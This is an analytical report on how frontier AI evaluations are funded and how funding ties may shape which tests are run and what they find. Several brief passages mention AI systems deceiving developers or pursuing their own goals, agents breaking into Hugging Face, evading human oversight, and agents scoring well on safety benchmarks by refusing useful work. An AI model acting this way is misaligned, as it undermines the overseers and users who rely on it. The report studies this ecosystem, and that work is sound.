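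Government priorities can also leave gaps that voters care about. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's work before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The institute cannot block a release and may not have tested Grok's image tool at all, so Dodds's remark does not show that it missed the fault. Just before she spoke, a minister said the government could use powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Those rules might let a regulator act on images like these, but someone would still have to pay to test for them before release.

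### What to test first when resources are short

Most countries will never have £60 million a year for this work. The international network has published advice from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) for evaluators with limited time, computing, access and expertise. The first step, which costs almost nothing, is to settle before any testing which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. For example, if a ministry has already decided not to give a model access to patient records, a costly test of how well the model protects those records can wait.

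INESIA then recommends a light test for signs of a problem, and a deeper one only if it finds any. Suppose a regulator would act if an agent could pass 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. The regulator tests the agent once on each of 50 tasks, which costs about $92 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. If the agent passes five, its score is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50), or about 4 percentage points. The true figure is very likely below 20%, and the regulator can spend its money elsewhere. If the agent passes 30, the plausible range is about 46% to 74%, and a larger test is worth paying for.

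The approach is weaker when a light test makes the model look less capable than it is. An agent that passes five tasks because its runs ended too early might pass 30 with a larger budget. The network therefore advises outside evaluators to keep adjusting how they draw out a model's abilities and to check their logs for errors. A light test can also miss rare misconduct. An agent that does nothing wrong in 50 independent attempts could still misbehave almost 6% of the time, far too often for a system that handles thousands of jobs a day.

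For this reason INESIA also asks evaluators to report the limits of their tests. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues in the same series that evaluators should publish as much as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks or data on biological weapons. If a small evaluation body follows both pieces of advice, a better-funded one can see which questions remain open and work on those without paying to repeat the first test.

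## Who pays the independent evaluators?

Evaluators outside government have to raise their own money for staff and computing. Some rely on donations, others charge the developers whose models they test, and a few have sold shares to investors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives the broadest picture of who pays. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and, as far as public disclosures allow, to that evaluator's funders.

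### What the system cards reveal

The study mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card, and classified 68% as internal. That leaves at most 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments.

Counting evaluations gives a short quiz the same weight as a long trial with human participants, so the internal share of spending could be quite different from 68%. The figure also depends on how researchers classify mixed cases, such as a developer running a university's test on its own model. If a tenth of the 353 internal evaluations were mixed cases and were counted as external, the internal share would fall to 61%. System cards also omit any independent tests that developers chose not to cite.

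*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. A test of this kind compares the real pattern with one in which evaluators draw their funders at random. For example, suppose ten evaluators each draw three funders from a pool of 30, with equal probability. Each funder would support one evaluator on average, and the probability that any funder supported six or more would be below 0.5%, so chance would be a poor explanation if one did.

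Funders differ in size and interests. A foundation that gives away $1 billion a year will probably support more evaluators than one that gives away $1 million, even if neither wants to dominate the field. A result above chance therefore shows that many evaluators depend on the same funders, but not that those funders coordinate or influence the findings.

Large foundations often publish their grants, while confidential contracts with developers leave no public trace, so a list of known funding may exaggerate the role of foundations. Donors that look separate may also be passing on the same person's money. Epoch AI's donors include both Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that Tallinn largely finances. Counting them as two independent funders makes Epoch AI's support look more diverse than it is.

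### METR's donations and free tokens

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Its first large funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED through which donors jointly fund projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a joint project with RAND, a nonprofit research institution. RAND focused on how people might misuse AI systems, while METR tested whether the systems could act as autonomous agents and helped companies and governments run such tests.

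METR's fundraising has since grown quickly. It told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is close to the $80 million a year that the British government had planned to spend on the AI Security Institute. But donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the two annual budgets could be much further apart.

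The money will pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of developers' monitoring systems, among other projects. Much of this work depends on skilled staff. In early 2026, for example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the AI Security Institute and pooled funds, and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell from it how much METR depends on any one donor.

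METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It could probably afford to buy the tokens for its standard tests. The most expensive of the June 2026 benchmark runs described earlier cost $2,270, so 1,000 runs at that price would cost about $2.3 million. Research and engineering could require far more tokens. METR depends on developers more for access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy, than for tokens.

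METR has also become stricter about donations from people who work at AI companies. In 2025 it was willing to accept them, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and those shares could lose value if an evaluator found a serious danger. Under the old limit, people with that kind of stake could have provided almost half of METR's budget. The words "at the direction of" also appear to cover donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. But the sentence does not mention former employees, who may still own shares, or outside investors. METR also has a separate conflict-of-interest policy.

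### Evaluators that work for developers

Epoch AI is also a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations, but it does paid work for AI companies. It developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI, and the arrangement later caused a dispute. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and ran a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic in 2024. Its public list of these projects omits fees and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

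Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and uses any profit to support its public research. When choosing projects, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. If rapid AI progress raised share prices, for example, it could spend the gains on studying the new systems. The drawback is that Epoch AI measures AI progress and also profits when AI companies do well. A single benchmark result would probably have little effect on a diversified portfolio, so this conflict of interest is likely weaker than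 the one created by a contract with the company whose model it is testing.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue their own goals, believes that developers should pay for evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and better-established industries, and that Apollo generally charges a market rate. Fees let an evaluator hire more people as demand grows, without asking a foundation for money each time. They also make the company being tested a customer that can go elsewhere.

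Apollo Research has several rules to limit this conflict. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. It also takes no other grants or investment from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It still has a reason to want those companies to hire it again.

Apollo Research previously operated as a nonprofit, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a public mission against its shareholders' returns. It said demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit.

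Apollo Research raised its first investment round, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to develop products. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property, which donors had helped to fund, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

Investors give Apollo Research a reason to sell products as well as evaluations. It is building tools to monitor AI coding agents, and will first seek customers among the leading companies that develop or use such agents. A developer could therefore buy these tools while Apollo Research is evaluating its model. The published conflict-of-interest rules predate the change by two months. They cover grants and investments from such a developer but do not mention product sales.

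Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and can put its mission first. The first person to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If decisions need a simple majority, the other two directors could still outvote him. Apollo Research plans to reserve a second seat if the board grows to six, which would keep the reserved share at one third.

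Other companies have been commercial from the start. *Third-Party Evals*, a talk by the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, describes a one-year-old public benefit company with four research engineers, which worked only on tests and audits for catastrophic risks. A company this small can be especially vulnerable to pressure from a client. If one developer provided half its revenue, losing that contract could force it to let two of its four engineers go.

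| Evaluator | Donations | Money or help from AI developers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Main source of income | No money, but free tokens and model access | None |
| Epoch AI | Main source of income | Paid projects | None listed |
| Apollo Research | Some philanthropy | Market-rate fees for evaluations | Venture capital since 2026 |

### Dependence on one large foundation

Donations can free an evaluator from relying on clients but leave it dependent on a single donor. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more, almost always with the amount. Between June 2022 and October 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave it $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million listed, or 96%. The total excludes fees, donations under $70,000, and a gift from Schmidt Sciences whose amount is not published.

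One way to express this concentration is as an effective number of donors:

> Effective number of donors = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one donor's share of the money. Ten equal donors would give a result of 10, and a single donor would give 1. Epoch AI's result is about 1.1, even though it lists eight donors with published amounts. METR lists more donors but not how much each gave, so the same calculation is impossible, and the longer list does not prove that METR's funding is more diverse.

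Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals include research and training as well as evaluations, so they show the foundation's importance to the field but not how much it spends on evaluations.

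Coefficient Giving's grants include a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI. The $22.7 million that Epoch AI lists for October 2026 is almost exactly a third of this, so it is probably the first instalment. Coefficient Giving also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

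The same funders also support other evaluators. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit that is developing tests for the EU AI Office. All three also support Epoch AI. METR's list includes Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but not Coefficient Giving, although METR says it has many other donors.

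Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and salaries that can compete for the best staff, which smaller donors often can't fund. It also makes decisions faster than it used to. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety, whereas applicants to NAIRR may wait three months for a decision.

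Faster decisions also mean that fewer people have to agree. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If those two people misjudge an evaluator that gets nearly all its money from the foundation, few other donors may be large enough to make up for the mistake.

A dominant funder's priorities can also shape the tests that governments use. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million. It wanted new benchmarks for AI agents, but only for abilities relevant to global catastrophes, such as cyberattacks or evading human oversight. It reported that developers and governments had already run pre-release tests using benchmarks funded through an earlier call. A government evaluator with its own budget can therefore still rely on tests that a private foundation chose to fund.

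Small, short grants have the opposite weakness. In one of its grants for manipulation tests, Founders Pledge gave Apart Research, a nonprofit that organises AI safety research, $200,000 for a six-month task force. That can pay for a useful set of tests, but the EU AI Office will need new results when new models appear, and those will require more funding.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that all of them ran on temporary support, such as research grants and credits from technology companies. None had all three of the following: its own computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the last two. The paper argues that project funding can produce good individual evaluations, but that the ability to evaluate is lost when the project ends unless something permanent remains. Epoch AI's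 three-year grant avoids that problem but increases dependence on one donor.

### Funders' ties to AI companies

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts the organisation's total giving at $7 billion. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. An evaluator that depends on Coefficient Giving therefore depends largely on one family's fortune.

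Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has said publicly that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz's approach is similar. Under this policy, an AI company's success means more money for people who study its risks. Tallinn has also said he is open to improving the policy.

A critic replied to Tallinn that an investment can look like an endorsement and can make it harder for the investor to speak out against the company later. The objection has some force even if the investor gives away all the profit, because a fall in the company's value would still leave less for the causes the investor cares about. But the link to any particular test is indirect, because the investor would have to influence the foundation, and the foundation would have to influence the evaluator. The investment alone does not show that either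 happened.

METR refuses donations from Anthropic engineers but accepts money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which an early Anthropic investor largely finances. There are reasons to treat the two differently, since an engineer may know METR's staff and work on the model they are testing. But if the main concern is a donor's financial stake in Anthropic, an early investor could have a much larger one.

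Funders and AI companies can also be connected through personal relationships. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Karnofsky disclosed this publicly and said Amodei had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding. He also said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. Disclosure lets others consider the relationship when they judge his advice, but it does not remove the financial interest.

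Coefficient Giving may soon depend much more on money from AI companies. Semafor describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new wealth from the industry. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly to help evaluators and other organisations prepare to use a possible wave of new donations well. It also wants more employees of leading AI companies to leave and start safety projects. These founders would understand the technology, but some might keep shares in their former employers.

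Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, according to the technology news site TNW. If donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion annually. The estimate depends on the value of the shares and on people keeping their pledges.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that funding for evaluators will rise and fall with the value of the companies they test. This is still a forecast, since most of what Coefficient Giving has spent came from Moskovitz and Tuna. If half of a foundation's budget came from AI company shares and those shares lost 60% of their value, the foundation would have 30% less to give. Evaluators might then have to cut staff just as struggling developers had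 more reason to take risks with safety.

Money that evaluators have already received would be safer. Some of them remember the demands to return grants from the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, after FTX collapsed in 2022. An interviewee in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not have to be returned, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. The risk is mainly to future payments. If Epoch AI does receive its $68 million in yearly instalments, about $45 million of it has yet to arrive.

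## Which evaluations get run, and which are left undone?

Even a well-designed evaluation can inform a decision only if a funder wants the question answered, the evaluator can afford the test, the developer allows the access the test requires, and somebody publishes the result.

Suppose researchers submit 100 sound proposals, 50 on cyberattacks and 50 on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Funders support 60% of the cyberattack proposals and 20% of the dependence proposals. Researchers then complete 30 studies of cyberattacks and 10 of dependence, so 75% of the finished work concerns cyberattacks, even though no individual study has a biased result.

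Further filters multiply the imbalance:

> Final ratio = ratio among proposals × ratio of success rates at each filter

Three cyberattack studies are funded for every dependence study. If developers then allowed the necessary access for 80% of the funded cyberattack studies but only 40% of the funded dependence studies, the ratio would double to 6 to 1. With 30 cyberattack studies and 10 dependence studies funded, 24 and 4 would go ahead, and cyberattack studies would make up 86% of the total.

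The finished studies do not show which filter, if any, caused an imbalance. If researchers had proposed 75 studies of cyberattacks and 25 of dependence, and funders had supported 40% of each, the result would again have been 30 and 10. An investigator has to see the rejected proposals as well to tell the two cases apart.

### How studies drop out

Funders can favour a topic openly, for example by earmarking money, or by offering grants that suit only some kinds of research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past grants mainly targeted technical safety, citing the UK institute's Alignment Project as an example. It asks funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, $100,000 would pay for about 54,000 rollouts, but only 1,000 hours of experts' time at an assumed $100 an hour. A funder that wanted the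 most data for its money would tend to choose automated tests, even with no preference between topics.

The cost of computing may also push academics away from some subjects. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) compared 25 research topics and found that purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of the papers on topics whose abstracts mentioned computing more often. In language modelling, a 10% increase in mentions of computing went with a 2.76% fall in the share from academic teams. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Academics can test those models once they are on sale, but have little chance to study how training decisions affect a leading model's safety.

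Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found less sign of such a filter. They reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers that used more computing received more citations, but computing was not strongly correlated with a paper's subject or method, or with whether its authors worked at a university or a company. However, the sample contains only published papers, so it excludes evaluations that researchers dropped because they cost too much.

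A study can have enough money and still lack access to the data it needs. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies hold the logs of how people use their products, reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust their models. Even if a foundation fully funded a study of emotional dependence, the researchers would have to recruit their own users or rely on old chat logs. Testing a model before release also cannot reveal every problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of agents relying on outdated information, which may show up only in real use.

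Programmes that offer free access have their own restrictions. Lavinda found that five of ten academic programmes limited applications to certain types of institution, and six did not say how long access would last. An evaluator that doesn't know how long its access will last can hardly plan a year of repeated tests.

Publication is the hardest filter to observe, because an unpublished test usually leaves no public trace. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. But publications also fell at three of the six universities in the study, where commercial secrecy is a less likely explanation.

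### Laboratory tests and real-world use

Strauss and colleagues compared the research of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories.

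Safety made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities', but they differed in which safety questions they studied. Company research focused increasingly on work done before a product's release, mainly alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

A separate keyword search covered high-stakes uses and risks of deployed systems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. It found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions involved. These made up 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'.

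| Subject | Company papers (share of 1,527) | University papers (share of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| All eight subjects | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

Companies wrote proportionally less about misinformation and medicine but twice as much about factual and coding errors. Commercial incentives could explain this, since customers notice when a product makes mistakes. But the numbers are small, and the gap between 4% and 6% is much less striking than how little either group published on these subjects.

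The keywords are also crude. The medical search used the keywords "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. The finance search counted any paper with "financial" in its title or abstract, and only 18% of the papers it found were about safety. The totals are uncertain too, as an appendix gives lower adjusted totals of 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

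The study's main limitation for the question of funding is that it compares where authors work, not who paid for the research. A company may have funded a university paper. The study attributes the companies' focus partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. Its data cannot separate these two explanations, and a researcher could hold that belief regardless of who funded the work.

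Some of the gaps have also started to close. Strauss and colleagues described research on the safety of AI agents as notably absent from company work. By May 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) listed 40 core benchmarks on the subject from all kinds of developers. Nine of them mainly test interactions among several agents, but all nine run in closed environments with restricted tools. Six of the nine measure only safety, so an agent could do well on them by refusing to do anything useful.

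### What developers and outsiders test for social impact

Reuel and colleagues examined the social-impact tests that companies and other developers chose to report. They read 186 reports released with models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 contained tests from both. They scored each source from 0 to 3 in seven categories of social impact, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

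First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the team collected developers' reports whether or not they mentioned social impacts, but found most third-party studies by searching for those topics. A third-party study that ignored bias would rarely have entered the sample. The scores also measure detail rather than test quality. They are strong evidence that developers reported little, but weaker evidence that third parties as a group were thorough.

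Developers' reporting has declined most clearly on environmental costs. The average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias scores followed a less regular trend, falling from an average of 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rising to 1.09 in the next quarter. Reporting has also declined within individual companies. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague statements for its latest release in the study. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

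The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. By contrast, developers regularly tested for sensitive content such as hate speech. Interviewees said this was because such content was easier to measure and business customers worried about their reputations.

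Third parties supply much of the missing evidence on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. They concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, so lesser-known models may get little scrutiny from anyone. They also depend on developers for information about training. To estimate a model's carbon emissions, for example, researchers need to know where its data centres are, because electricity is cleaner in some places than in others. One interviewee said that some computing providers would not even reveal a postcode, and a larger grant would not solve that problem.

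The study leaves out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because their subjects, such as biosecurity, are outside its seven categories. So it cannot show whether developers moved effort from social impacts to dangerous capabilities. Some severe risks have also had little coverage. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared a set of public benchmarks with the capabilities listed in the EU code and found no questions on self-replication or on automating AI research, and only five on autonomy. A count of questions is weak evidence about agent tests such as METR's RE-Bench, which does measure research skills. But it does show that common benchmarks have gaps on catastrophic risks, not only on social harms.

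### Industry funding before 2023

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, come closer to measuring funding directly. They used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who paid for the research. Their data run from 1998 to 2022, before the rapid growth in spending on large language models, and cover AI research in general, not just evaluations.

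Industry funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported 51% of papers and industry supported 10%, while the rest acknowledged no funding. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and the count may miss gifts of computing or model access. Even so, public agencies and nonprofits probably had more influence than companies over which academic projects went ahead.

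Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. This attention could help a company's preferred topics spread, because researchers often build on well-known work. The difference could also arise because companies support researchers who were already prominent, or because industry-funded papers introduce widely used tools.

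The paper also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding. This comparison is less reliable because the percentages divide each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the division gives a larger group a lower percentage, and there were five times as many papers with public or nonprofit funding as with industry funding. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. The paper treats this as meaning that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but that share is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

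Citations are weak evidence that industry money was narrowing AI research before 2023. Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but the share of its citations that went to other industry-funded papers was only about two percentage points above the average across all funding types. The excess was larger for publicly funded papers citing each other and for unfunded papers citing each other. The range of subjects cited also hardly differed. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% in unfunded papers.

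### Could something else explain the gaps?

A topic is neglected when it gets less testing than its importance warrants, and counting papers cannot establish that. Funders may pay for more tests of biological weapons risks than of stereotypes because a single attack could kill a great many people. A decision-maker would also need to know how much another test would help, since it might take ten good studies to settle a narrow question and more than a hundred to settle a broad one.

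Researchers' own interests could produce the same pattern. In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many of the researchers interviewed said their type of research had not fundamentally changed when they moved from a university to a company. If that is still true, companies may differ from universities mainly because they hire people who already work on certain subjects. But people's memories of their own motives are imperfect evidence, and the interviews were done long before the current boom.

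Researchers' interests also change with the technology. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and related topics fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking or constraining models grew as chatbots came into use. Fairness stayed at about 40% of ethics papers over the same period. Academic interest in bias therefore seems to have held steady, so a general loss of interest is unlikely to explain why developers reported less about it.

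Regulation can direct testing without any grant. A company that signs the EU code must examine four named risks, and Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that legal requirements were a reason to run a test. The difficulty of writing a test also affects which risks get covered. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks, or 81%, covered risks already recognised and understood. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can write a test question about a failure that no one has thought of.

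Difficulty cannot explain the whole decline in environmental reporting, because developers had published detailed figures in earlier years. The interviews suggest that they stopped mainly to protect their reputations, which points to selective publication rather than a shortage of grants. Nonprofit developers' overall scores for social-impact reporting were no better than companies', and government developers scored lower still, so replacing commercial money with public money might not have been enough to reverse the decline.

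Research on social media has the same problem of cause and effect. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. A company might well prefer studies of users' mistakes to studies of its own product. But the researchers say they cannot tell whether industry ties changed scientists' priorities or whether companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them.

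### Comparisons that could isolate funding

No study appears to have isolated the effect of funding on which AI evaluations get run. Dave and colleagues explain that questions about the evaluation ecosystem are hard to study because they are counterfactual. The investigator has to know what evaluators would have done with different funding. Researchers in other fields have found ways to estimate such counterfactuals.

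Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health had reserved for narrow topics. Unrelated limits on the agency's budget gave some applicants with equally good proposals different chances of winning, so comparing them separates the effect of the money from that of being a better or more interested scientist. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

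Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change the direction of their work by 30%, which is more than the agency's common grants provide. The journal version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. The price may be lower in AI, where an evaluator can often reuse the same software to test a different risk.

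If it takes a lot of money to get researchers to change topics, funding may affect which teams survive more than what each team studies. It may also change grant proposals more than the research itself. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found that large European and American programmes clearly changed the mix of projects they funded, but had a more moderate effect on the papers that followed. A list of AI grants by topic could therefore overstate how much funders have changed the research.

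In early 2025, American agencies' funding priorities changed suddenly, and news reports revealed that the agencies were screening research for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses 28,081 economics papers from January 2020 to June 2026 to compare economists at American universities that relied heavily on federal money with those at universities that relied on it less, before and after the change. The share of papers that used the flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the heavily reliant universities than at the others.

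About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, so economists did more than reword their abstracts. The result was similar when the researchers excluded papers with federal funding, which suggests that economists avoided the topics even when no grant was directly at stake. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers classified each author only by their own university, so its size is uncertain.

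The UK AI Security Institute's decision in February 2025 not to focus on bias would allow a similar comparison. Suppose the share of bias tests fell from 30% to 18% among evaluators who relied on the institute for money, and from 30% to 25% among those who did not. The second group's 5-point fall would be an estimate of the general decline, and the other 7 points of the first group's fall would be an estimate of the institute's effect. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimate would be too low if the decision also led evaluators without the institute's money to avoid bias tests, perhaps in the hope of a future grant.

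*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) proposed comparing researchers' papers before and after they joined a company with those of similar researchers who stayed in academia. This would show whether people changed subject when they changed employer. It would not by itself show that the new job caused the change, because a researcher whose interests were already changing might take a company job for that reason. The same method could track evaluators' work before and after their first grant from a developer.

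The Alignment Project already has the records to compare similar applicants with and without grants. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 without a grant. Investigators could check how many of the 41 teams did the research anyway, and what the others worked on instead. They would have to adjust for the panel's scores, since the funded proposals were probably better on average. If about half the teams in each group did the planned work, the standard error of the difference between the groups' rates would be √(0.25 ÷ 60 + 0.25 ÷ 41), or about 10 percentage points. The comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, so several funders would have to combine their records to find a smaller one.

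## Does funding change what evaluations find?

Funding changes a finding when the same evaluators, testing the same model with the same resources, would have reported something different if someone else had paid. Nobody appears to have run that comparison for AI evaluations. The next best evidence comes from drug trials, two disputes about AI benchmarks, and the conduct of evaluators who have criticised companies they depend on.

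### How a tie could bias a result

A backer can get a good result without asking for one, because evaluators make many small decisions during a test, and their tie to the backer could influence any of them.

| Route | What a biased evaluator might do | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of metric | Report the measure that suits the backer | A plan registered before the test, or the full data |
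| Effort | Stop early or use a weak scaffold | A repeat by a separately funded team with a larger budget |
| Wording | Describe a bad result gently | Drafts from before and after the company's review |
| Delay | Hold bad news until after a release | The dates when tests ended and reports appeared |
| Non-publication | Drop an unwelcome report | A register of tests, made before anyone knows the results |
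| Fear of losing access | Avoid questions or claims that might annoy the developer | Contracts, testimony from staff, or a change in tone once the evaluator no longer needs the developer |

Evaluators can greatly change a result by choosing a different metric, without reporting a false number. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. In eight attempts, it has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.3⁸, or less than 0.01%, chance of succeeding every time. The 94% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, but an evaluator who wanted to reassure people could publish the 30% figure or the one below 0.01% instead.

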